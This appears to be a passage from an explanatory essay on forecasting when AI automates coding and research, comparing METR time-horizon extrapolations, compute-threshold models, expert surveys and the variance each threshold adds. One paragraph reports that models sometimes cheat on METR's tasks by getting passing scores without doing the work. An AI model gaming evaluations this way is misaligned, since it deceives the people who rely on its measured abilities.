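| Lifland, on real work | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 6 months | 1 week to 12 years |
| Lifland, on METR's tasks | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo | until April 2026 | Automated Coder | 3 years | none given |
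| Kokotajlo | from April 2026 | Automated Coder | 1 year | none given |

The task length Lifland required on METR's tasks is about 80 times Jurkovic's. At the 4.5-month doubling time they assumed, that difference would put their dates more than two years apart. Yet both got a median of 2027 from this method, presumably because their simulations let doublings speed up and let AI accelerate its own development, which shortens the final doublings. All the ranges in the table are also matters of opinion. Lifland conceded that 1,200 years sounds high, but he thought the gap between the test and real work might be that large.

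The 80% reliability threshold has a less solid basis than the precision of the horizons suggests. By METR's definition, a program as good as the human testers would probably succeed less than half the time if it had to match their speed and cost. AI abilities are more uneven than people's, so the two forecasters wanted a higher figure. They chose 80% partly because METR already reports horizons at that level, and noted that one can always express a different reliability as a different horizon.

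Their other method allows for real work more explicitly, and Lifland trusted it more for that reason. It starts from the date when the forecasters expect AI to master RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research-engineering tasks, then adds the months of progress needed to close each remaining gap. The first gap is to month-long tasks that still come with clear instructions and automatic feedback, which Lifland put at 18 months and Jurkovic at 16. The later gaps include handling very large code bases, working from a vague description, juggling several connected projects and specialising in a company's own work. Leaving out speed and cost, Lifland's medians for the later gaps add up to about 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Jurkovic's to about 11. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch put the first gap lower, at about 13 months, but their later gaps add up to about 48. They put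 the vague-description gap alone at 18 months, compared with six for Lifland and three for Jurkovic. Breaking the threshold into parts didn't reduce the disagreement, but it showed that most of it was about the later gaps.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder milestone with the Automated Coder, an AI that, working alone, would be as productive as a company's human coders working without AI. The team still has to guess which horizon corresponds to the milestone, and Kokotajlo's guess was three years. In April 2026 he lowered it to one year, which removes 1.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that brings the date forward by about six months.

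He had said in December that he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend. He couldn't decide between a task length of one month and one of a hundred years, which are more than ten doublings apart. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up human programmers, if someone had measured it well every six months or so. He thinks it reasonable to guess that once AI makes coders ten or a hundred times faster, it will also be getting noticeably better at choosing experiments. He finds this link easier to defend than any particular task length. But a particular speedup would still be a threshold, and so far nobody has a good enough series of measurements to extrapolate.

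Another way around the problem is to estimate what share of the work falls in tasks longer than a given length. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does this using METR's tasks and GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. It weights each task by its length, because one 40-hour job takes as many hours as 80 half-hour ones. An AI could then become useful gradually, as its horizon covers tasks that make up a growing share of the hours. The estimate depends on the sample, and neither METR's suite nor GDPval is a random sample of the work coders do at AI companies.

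### The forecast in doublings

In May 2026 the best 80% horizon METR had measured was 3 hours 6 minutes. The number of doublings needed to reach a longer horizon is

$$\text{doublings} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{3.1\ \text{hours}}\right)$$

Reaching a work-month takes log₂(167 / 3.1), or 5.8, doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. The table uses doubling times of four months, which Kokotajlo took as the pace since companies began training models heavily by trial and error, and 6.5 months, close to the average since 2019. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

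| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 6.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 1.9 years (spring 2028) | 3.1 years (mid-2029) |
| One year | 9.3 | 3.1 years (mid-2029) | 5.1 years (mid-2031) |
| Three years | 10.9 | 3.6 years (end of 2029) | 5.9 years (spring 2032) |
| Ten years | 12.7 | 4.2 years (mid-2030) | 6.9 years (spring 2033) |
| A hundred years | 16.0 | 5.3 years (autumn 2031) | 8.7 years (early 2035) |

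Because each doubling takes so little time, the trend reaches even extremely long tasks in under a decade. Kokotajlo's two extremes, a month and a hundred years, differ by a factor of 1,200, but the trend reaches them only 3.4 years apart at the faster pace of four months per doubling and 5.5 years apart at the slower pace. A work-year at the faster pace and a work-month at the slower one both give mid-2029, so a date alone doesn't show which threshold a forecaster has in mind.

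The table assumes that each doubling takes the same time. The AI Futures team prefers a trend that speeds up as tasks get longer, which would put the lower rows closer together in time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to doubt that doublings in task length are equal steps. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while elsewhere difficulty rose fairly steadily. So going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models seemed to improve faster than they really did as they crossed the easy stretch. The steadier relation at longer lengths is more favourable to the table,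 but only up to the longest tasks METR has.

### How far along AI already is

METR's test does not measure task lengths beyond a day or so. In March 2026 it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and estimates for the others. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Every requirement in the table is longer than any task in the test, so an AI could reach one without METR being able to confirm it. Kokotajlo had worried that METR would give up measuring by 2027, because long tasks cost so much to build and to time.

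Within the range of the test, the choice of tasks matters most, and it can often move a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, so the noise probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models.

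Better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at nine hours. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A forecast that starts from the 80% horizon, like the one above, may therefore start about one doubling too low, which would make its dates four to six months late.

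Cheating adds a larger uncertainty. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, and METR's reviewers look for such runs before METR publishes a figure. In June 2026, METR gave three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The lowest must come from counting cheating as failure and the highest from counting it as success. Those two are 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and two of the three figures are far above that. METR had added no new model to its chart by early September, so the May figure remained the best available starting point.

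## The share of work automated as the threshold

A forecaster who uses a single threshold, such as a one-month time horizon or 10^35 FLOP, counts no effect from AI until the trend reaches it and the full effect afterwards. But AI that could do a fifth of the world's office work would already matter a great deal, and if some of that work were AI research, the trend would speed up. So some forecasters now plot the share of tasks AI can do against effective compute. They still have to decide where the curve reaches 100% and how steeply it climbs.

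### Davidson's two points

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could "readily" do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. He counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, including the thinking a plumber does to work out what he is looking at. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if businesses would profit from adapting to it and could do so within a year.

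Davidson estimated that automating 20% of cognitive work would take 10^32 FLOP and automating all of it would take 10^36, both with 2020 algorithms. He based the upper figure on Cotra's distribution, which he raised by an order of magnitude because doing all cognitive work is harder than transforming the economy. He also cut the chance that the requirement exceeds evolution's computation from 10% to 4%.

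He calls the distance between the two points the effective FLOP gap. His evidence for its size pointed in several directions:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. Having used both, Davidson guessed that two more steps that large would cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
- GPT-style models looked likely to master some language benchmarks about four orders of magnitude before others, and paid work is more varied than benchmarks.
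- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, which seemed enough. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so this gives a gap of two.
- If training on ten-second tasks is enough for the first 20% of work, and the rest takes training on month-long tasks, the difference in horizon alone is more than five.

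Davidson also thought that companies would find it awkward to automate only part of a job, which would narrow the gap. He settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible. The brain comparison is the weakest of his arguments, since AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and could therefore take over much work long before it was generally capable. He admits that starting at 20% is "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world might already have changed.

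The gap matters because automation speeds up further automation. If AI does half the tasks in some activity, people can concentrate on the other half. This at least doubles output, and by Davidson's estimate of the bottlenecks, it could raise output as much as eightfold. When the activity is chip design or AI research, effective compute then grows faster. In his best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with rising human investment alone and about five with AI's help. If the 100% point stays fixed, a wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier because AI begins to help sooner.

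The feedback also makes the date less sensitive to the threshold. Davidson compared requirements of 10^33 and 10^39 FLOP, and widened the gap from three orders of magnitude to six for the higher requirement. His model's date moved from 2038 to 2050, while the date from Cotra's method moved from 2043 to 2062. The threshold still matters a lot. His simulations gave a median of 2043 for the automation of all cognitive tasks, and when he used a distribution of requirements centred on 10^31 instead, the median fell to 2034.

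Because a curve has implications for the present, Davidson could discard combinations of inputs that implied AI in 2023 could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. Discarding them lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who uses a single threshold can't make this kind of check until the trend reaches it.

### GATE's straight line

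Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), an economic model that anyone can run online, with a simpler curve. The automated share f stays at a starting value f₀ until effective compute C is within Δ orders of magnitude of the full requirement T, and then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

By default T is 10^36.5 FLOP, f₀ is 10%, and Δ is 55% of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch put at 5 × 10^25. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude, so Δ is 5.9. The line begins to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further order of magnitude automates another 15% of tasks. At 10^33 FLOP, AI can do 47% of them.

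Epoch based the starting value of 10% on two rough arguments. Spending on computers had risen to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which under the model's equations implies that about a tenth of tasks were automated. A study of the American economy from 1987 to 2017 also found a change of about the same size. Epoch says it has "only weak evidence" for Δ, and it derives the default from the prospect of substantial automation over the next decade, during which compute would grow by five orders of magnitude.

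T again comes from Cotra, as "a rough central estimate", although 10^36.5 is well above the middle of her distribution. The units also seem to be mismatched, because Cotra counts FLOP with 2020 algorithms and GATE counts them with 2025 algorithms. Correcting for five years of algorithmic progress, at the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Epoch cites for language models, would lower her figure by two orders of magnitude. Users who notice the mismatch can make the correction themselves, because GATE lets them choose any T from 10^33 to 10^41.

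The same distribution has been used with three definitions of the threshold. Cotra applied it to a tenfold speed-up in growth, Davidson to the automation of all cognitive tasks, and GATE to the automation of all labour in the economy, without distinguishing mental from manual work. Only Davidson added an order of magnitude to account for the change in definition.

The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, nine years before Davidson's median, even though GATE's requirement is three times larger. Most of the difference must come from the trend. GATE calculates how much a planner who foresaw AI's benefits would invest, and that planner spends heavily straight away.

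### Kwa's curve for AI research

One possible threshold for AI taking over AI research is a time horizon of a month or a year. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, left time horizons out of the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). He considers them too poorly defined for the AI Futures Model to depend on them as much as it does. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

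In his model, software efficiency S improves at the rate

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

L is the number of human researchers, C is physical compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that remain, so automating 90% of tasks puts ten times as many people on each remaining task, and automating 99% puts a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labour and compute helps, and β sets how fast further improvements get harder to find.

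The automated share depends on effective compute, the product of C and S:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^{v}}$$

This is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the same kind that METR fits to a model's success rates. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research tasks, and it sets the curve's position. The parameter v, which Kwa calls the automation velocity, sets the slope. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

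Kwa sets E by assuming that the automated share in January 2026 was between 25% and 50%, rather than by giving a figure in FLOP. A share in that range would mean that AI was making researchers between a third faster and twice as fast. If the share was 50%, E equals the level of effective compute that month. If it was 25%, E is 5 to 100 times that level, depending on v. He assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. He describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around.

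The formula then shows how much further effective compute has to grow before AI can do 99% of the work:

| 1/v | Growth that lifts the share from 50% to 73% | Orders of magnitude to 99%, if the share was 50% | Orders of magnitude to 99%, if the share was 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 2.85 (middle of the range) | 17-fold | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 8.4 | 10.4 |

The requirement ranges from 3 to 10.4 orders of magnitude, about as wide as Davidson's range for his gap. Kwa assumes that software initially improves fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At a constant 13-fold, the two corners of the table are more than six years apart. Most of that comes from the slope, which moves the requirement by five to seven orders of magnitude, while the guess about the present share moves it by two at most. (Kwa's own sensitivity analysis also finds that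 a slow v delays the date more than most other inputs do.)

Evidence about the slope is beginning to appear, at least for the wider economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was gradual and spread over many kinds of work, with little sign that AI was suddenly mastering one kind after another.

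If these success rates followed Kwa's curve and effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, a rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters would imply a 1/v of about 7, and a rise to 75% would imply 4.6. Both are slower than the slowest value he allows. The comparison is crude, because a 70% chance of doing a task acceptably isn't the same as automating 70% of tasks, and AI research may well be easier to automate than the average text-based job. Still, it gives some reason to doubt the top row of the table.

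### Where the curve ends

Kwa stops at 99% automation because his logistic curve never reaches 100%. He chose a logistic partly because it is the simplest function that stays between 0 and 1, and partly because he expects each step in ability, once AI does more than half the work, to automate a constant fraction of what is left. He also wanted to be conservative, and a model without full automation has no point at which people stop contributing and runaway progress begins.

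A curve with no endpoint gives a date only if the forecaster picks a threshold, and Kwa picks the point at which AI does 99% of the work. If he had picked 90%, the requirement would have been 1.6 to 4.4 orders of magnitude lower, which is 1.4 to 3.9 years of progress at the initial pace. Each extra nine after 99% raises the requirement by about 1/v orders of magnitude. His median date for 99% is in 2032 (mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another). A reader who thinks the last 1% includes something essential, such as choosing what to work on, should expect the decisive date to be later. Kwa would reply that most of his simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035 without automating the last 1%.

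The AI Futures Project wanted a date for the full automation of coding. Its model also uses a logistic curve, but one that levels off at 105%. The share therefore passes 100% at a finite amount of compute, where an ordinary logistic curve would be at 95%, and the model doesn't use the rest of the curve. METR's note calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary". The figure is a mathematical convenience, but it affects the forecast. With the position and slope of the curve held fixed and 1/v in the middle of Kwa's range, a ceiling of 101% would raise the compute needed for full automation about a hundredfold.

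In practice the team works out the effective compute for its Automated Coder from the time horizon it thinks one needs, not from the ceiling, so Kokotajlo's choice between one year and three years still determines where the curve must end.

### Every task, every occupation

All these curves depend on people knowing what 100% of tasks would mean. The best evidence that they don't comes from surveys in which researchers estimate milestone dates directly, without a model.

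*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey that the AI Futures team cited. The survey asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. The answers gave even odds of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116.

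If these dates came from a compute forecast, the 69 years between them would correspond to 27 orders of magnitude of compute, at the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Cotra's assumptions imply. That is more than the whole span of her estimates. Hardly anyone believes that automating occupations takes that much more compute than automating the tasks they consist of.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have considered physical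 work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or have taken full automation to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for decision-makers, makes that last misreading. It says the date is later because full automation of labour requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question told respondents to leave deployment out.

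The form of the question had a large effect on forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. When asked for the year in which the chance of automating every task would reach 50%, respondents gave an answer 17 years away. When asked for the probability by certain fixed years, they gave answers that put the 50% date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally because they had no way to tell which was more accurate.

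AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 1,580 researchers gave usable answers:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
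| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both dates moved earlier and the gap between them narrowed, but it is still longer than most careers, and the reason for it remains unclear. Portfolio adds that only about 10% of those invited replied, and that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Neither problem obviously explains why the same respondents are so much more cautious about occupations than about tasks.

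The years 2042 and 2098 come from the same survey, but a reader who saw them in separate news stories could easily mistake them for an optimist's and a pessimist's forecasts of one event.

### Revenue as a measure of the share

Using revenue as the threshold avoids some of the difficulty of measuring the share of work automated, because companies report their revenue and nobody has to judge whether an AI really did a task. The AI Futures team's revenue extrapolation reaches $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, though the team isn't sure what level of revenue should count as AGI.

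Davidson's figures suggest other levels. About half of world output, or $50 trillion, goes to pay for human labour. AI that automated 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, and AI that automated 1% would be worth about $0.5 trillion. Reading these as AI companies' revenue gives the following dates:

| Share of labour automated | Yearly revenue | Date on the same trend |
|---|---|---|
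| 1% | $0.5 trillion | spring 2028 |
| 20% | $10 trillion | spring 2030 |
| 100% | $50 trillion | mid-2031 |

However, AI companies don't collect the full value of the work their systems do. Competition pushes prices down, customers keep part of the saving, and once machines do a task cheaply, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it. If AI companies kept a tenth of the value, they would earn $1 trillion when AI had automated 20% of labour, and the trend reaches that figure in autumn 2028, a year and a half earlier. If they kept a hundredth, the date would be early 2027. The extrapolation therefore needs an estimate of the fraction they will keep. Today's prices are a poor guide to that fraction because they come from a market in which AI does very little of the world's work.

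The growth rate may not last either. The AI Futures Project points out that every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, though it thinks AI could be an exception because AI can in principle do everything. The team gives the revenue trend some weight but prefers to extrapolate what AI systems can do.

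## How much of the spread comes from the threshold

Forecasters who use these thresholds usually publish a range of dates. The range is wide partly because they don't know what the target achievement requires and partly because they don't know how fast the trend will run. When a forecast is just a gap divided by a growth rate, one can calculate how much of the width comes from each uncertainty. More elaborate models need a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and recording how far the date moves.

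### Splitting the variance

If the threshold is D orders of magnitude above today's level and the trend gains g orders of magnitude a year, the wait is D/g years. If the true threshold is one order of magnitude higher than the forecaster assumed, the wait grows by 1/g years, whatever the value of D. A small error of Δg in the growth rate changes the wait by about D·Δg/g² years, which increases with D because the error accumulates every year until the trend reaches the threshold.

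Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of s_T orders of magnitude for the threshold and s_g orders of magnitude a year for the growth rate, and that the two errors are unrelated. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add:

$$s_{\text{date}}^2 \approx \left(\frac{s_T}{g}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{D\, s_g}{g^2}\right)^2$$

The threshold contributes the first term and the trend contributes the second.

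Without the 10% reserve, the medians of Cotra's weighted anchors centre on 10^34.5 FLOP, with a standard deviation, s_T, of 3.45 orders of magnitude. That centre is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. For the growth rate, one can use the size of a past forecasting error. By the figures in Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, and actual growth was 1.03. The midpoint is 0.79, and half the difference is 0.24.

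With these numbers, the threshold contributes 3.45/0.79, or 4.4 years, and the trend contributes 11 × 0.24/0.79², or 4.2 years. Together they give a standard deviation of about six years, and the threshold accounts for 52% of the variance. The split changes with the size of the gap:

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | From the threshold | From the trend | Threshold's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
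| 17.5 | 4.4 years | 6.7 years | 30% |
| 11 | 4.4 years | 4.2 years | 52% |
| 8 | 4.4 years | 3.1 years | 67% |
| 4 | 4.4 years | 1.5 years | 89% |

The table keeps s_T fixed, but s_T should shrink as computation grows without producing transformative AI, because that growth rules out the lowest thresholds. Effective compute had reached about 10^30 FLOP by 2026, well past the lifetime anchor's 10^28. Dropping that anchor raises the centre of the remaining anchors to 10^34.9 and cuts their standard deviation to 3.15. The gap between 2026 effective compute and the new centre is then about five orders of magnitude, and the threshold still accounts for about 80% of the variance. Progress along the trend has reduced uncertainty about the trend's contribution much faster than uncertainty about the threshold.

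The calculation behind these shares treats each anchor as a single number, but Cotra gave each one a distribution. If every anchor had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the threshold's share at a gap of 11 would rise from 52% to 59%, and including the probability reserved for requirements above every anchor would raise it further. The value of s_g applies to the average growth rate over the whole wait. Fast and slow years partly cancel, so a forecaster who is uncertain only about year-to-year fluctuations should use a smaller value.

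The formula is also an approximation for small errors, and an error of 0.24 is large relative to 0.79. A gap of 11 orders of magnitude would close in 20 years at 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, 14 years at 0.79, and under 11 years at 1.03. Slow growth therefore delays the date by six years, while fast growth advances it by only three, and a single standard deviation can't represent this asymmetry.

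For task lengths, the spread can be measured in doublings instead. Treating Kokotajlo's extremes of one month and a hundred years as an 80% range for the required horizon gives a standard deviation of four doublings around three years. If the doubling time is between four and 6.5 months, then starting from METR's May 2026 figure, the threshold contributes 1.6 years to the spread and the trend contributes 1.1, so the threshold accounts for about 70% of the variance. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the doubling time is steady.

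### Forecasts that leave out half the uncertainty

Cotra gave the training requirement a distribution but entered a single value for each of the trends in computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so all the spread in dates in her main forecast comes from the threshold. METR instead fixed its threshold at one month, so all of its two-year interval came from the trend. Neither spread includes all of the forecaster's uncertainty.

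Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Direct Approach, made this objection to Cotra's forecast in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Her distribution for the compute requirement ran from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, but the final curve, with its median of 2052, left out her uncertainty about the trends. Barnett thought that including it would make the curve much wider. He acknowledged that her claims were modest, that she had run a sensitivity analysis, and that she had said she spent relatively little time on the trends. He was criticising what other people concluded from the curve as much as the curve itself.

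Barnett also thought Cotra's forecast had the price of computation falling too fast. She had it halving every 2.5 years, while a study he cited found that it had halved about every 3.5 years over the preceding decade. Cotra had reasoned that the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change in hardware, and that a new Nvidia chip looked like a return to faster progress. Barnett found both reasons weak. He gave about a 20% chance that prices would start falling reliably faster within 20 years and keep doing so for another 30.

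Barnett's slower rate of price improvement has a modest effect on the near part of the forecast. With Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and a gap of 11 orders of magnitude takes about 31 years to close instead of 28. The effect on the highest thresholds is larger. Her six orders of magnitude of price improvement take 70 years at his rate instead of 50, and the improvement ends around 2090 instead of 2070. So Barnett's argument that the slower trend makes it harder to rerun evolution this century is stronger than any argument about the median.

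He concluded that a corrected forecast would be later and less certain, and that it barely narrowed his earlier range of roughly 10 to 100 years. A commenter pointed out that a wider distribution puts more probability at both ends, so doubts about the trend should also raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter also suggested that prices for the chips used in large training runs might fall faster than computing prices in general, at least for a decade or so.

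Another commenter gave a reason to doubt any long extrapolation. The cost of a leading chip factory has doubled about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion when world output was about $85 trillion. At these rates, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by around 2080, so the two trends can't both continue until then. Each new factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady, but the commenter's point was that a factory has to be built whole.

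### Changing only the trends

The rerun of Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs shows how far doubts about the trend can move the date when the threshold stays put. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the chance that the computation for transformative AI is affordable by various years:

| Trend inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
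| Cotra's best guesses | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The rerun treats the aggressive and conservative rows as the ends of a 90% interval, but they are probably more extreme than that, because each combines unlikely values for price, spending and the pace of algorithmic progress, all in the same direction.

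Spending accounts for more of the difference from Cotra than any other input the superforecasters supplied. She expected the cost of the largest training run to double every 2.5 years from 2025 on, and they expected it to double every 8.4. They also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Together, these spending and price forecasts imply that the computation in the largest run doubles every 2.8 years, compared with 1.25 in Cotra's forecast, so each order of magnitude takes about nine years instead of four. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting computing requirements to halve every 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. But the organisers had asked them about one image-recognition test, where progress is probably easier than on anything as general as transformative AI.

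The two groups weren't always answering the same question, since the superforecasters gave retail prices for chips and Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that big companies get. The results also depend on whose forecasts are used. The most aggressive inputs from the tournament's other experts gave a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly above Cotra's figure. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the rerun, separately picked the value she found most plausible for each trend and got 53%.

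Commenters disagreed about whether the rerun mattered. One argued that the training requirement is the most influential and most subjective input, and that the rerun had not changed it. Keeping Cotra's trends but replacing her distribution for that requirement with one the commenter found reasonable gives a median of about 2030. Hadshar accepted that someone with that view could treat the trend inputs as negligible. But for someone who accepts Cotra's requirement, those inputs move the median by 40 years.

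The formula shows why both could be right. A forecaster who puts the threshold just above today's level has a small D, so errors in the trend, which D multiplies, have less effect on the forecast. However, another commenter noticed that the superforecasters expected so little growth in spending that their numbers would delay even a forecast with a low threshold. At that rate, a gap of two orders of magnitude in physical compute takes 18 years to close.

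### Whether hardware drives the result

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast depends mainly on how far computer hardware improves, a question on which she was no expert. He cited a sensitivity analysis in which her model gives a 52% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if the price of computation improves 864-fold (a conventional 144-fold gain times a further factor of six). With the full improvement she assumed, the chance is 78%. With no improvement, it is still 34%, which he found absurd.

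The 34% is less surprising given that developers can still spend more on each training run and improve their algorithms, and that Cotra gave some weight to thresholds not far above the compute they had already used. But the trend still matters, since hardware alone changes the chance by 44 percentage points.

The rise from 34% to 52% comes from about three orders of magnitude of improvement, and the remaining 26 points come from about four more. (These figures add up to seven orders of magnitude, one more than the limit in Cotra's report, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The chance rises by around six points for each order of magnitude, about what one should expect when the requirement is spread over some twenty of them. A later essay repeated the figures wrongly, so that the first 18 points appeared to come from only a sixfold improvement. If that were right, the model's response would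 have been implausibly uneven, since the next several-thousandfold improvement added only 26 points. A commenter, who disclosed that he is married to Cotra, traced the mistake, and the essay's author corrected it.

The same commenter argued that seven orders of magnitude is a lot of uncertainty for one input, because physics limits how much hardware can improve and ordinary engineering makes some improvement likely. He also thought that the results for the next 10 or 20 years, which people might act on, hardly changed. In his view, the forecast depends mainly on the uncertainty over horizon lengths, which spreads the requirement about as widely as the range from a human lifetime to evolution.

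On his reading, if the distribution assigns about 5% to each order of magnitude, the near-term chance of arrival in a given year is 5% times the orders of magnitude gained that year. This comes to 2% a year at 2.5-fold annual growth and about 5% at 10.7-fold. Doubling the orders of magnitude gained per year therefore raises the yearly chance as much as doubling the probability assigned to the next order of magnitude.

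### The shape of the time-horizon trend

So far the growth rate has been uncertain but steady. With task lengths, forecasters disagree about whether each doubling will take as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes τ months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor. Then n doublings take

$$\text{wait} = \tau\,\frac{1 - d^{\,n}}{1 - d}$$

When d is 1, the wait is nτ. When d is below 1, the trend is superexponential, and infinitely many doublings take only τ/(1 − d) in total. If the first doubling takes four months and d is 0.9, the horizon reaches infinity in 40 months.

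The table applies the formula from METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, with a first doubling of four months:

| Each doubling's length, relative to the last | Wait for a one-year horizon | Wait for a three-year horizon | Wait for a hundred-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.8 years | 4.7 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.95 | 2.5 years | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |
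| 0.9 | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.8 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

How much the threshold matters depends on how doubling times change. Raising it from one year to a hundred years moves the forecast date by four years if each doubling is 5% slower than the last, but by only two months if each is 20% faster. This probably partly explains why Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians match.

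One input to the AI Futures Model plays the role of d, but it applies to growth in effective compute instead of calendar time. In METR's note on a simpler model, Kwa reports that plausible values of this input move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures team replied that the model also allows doublings to get harder, so the date could in principle be arbitrarily late.

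In the AI Futures Project's account of the model, Kokotajlo reports that replacing the superexponential trend in his own settings with a steady one delays the Automated Coder by about five years, to 2034. If the steady trend has a four-month doubling time, the date is 2030.

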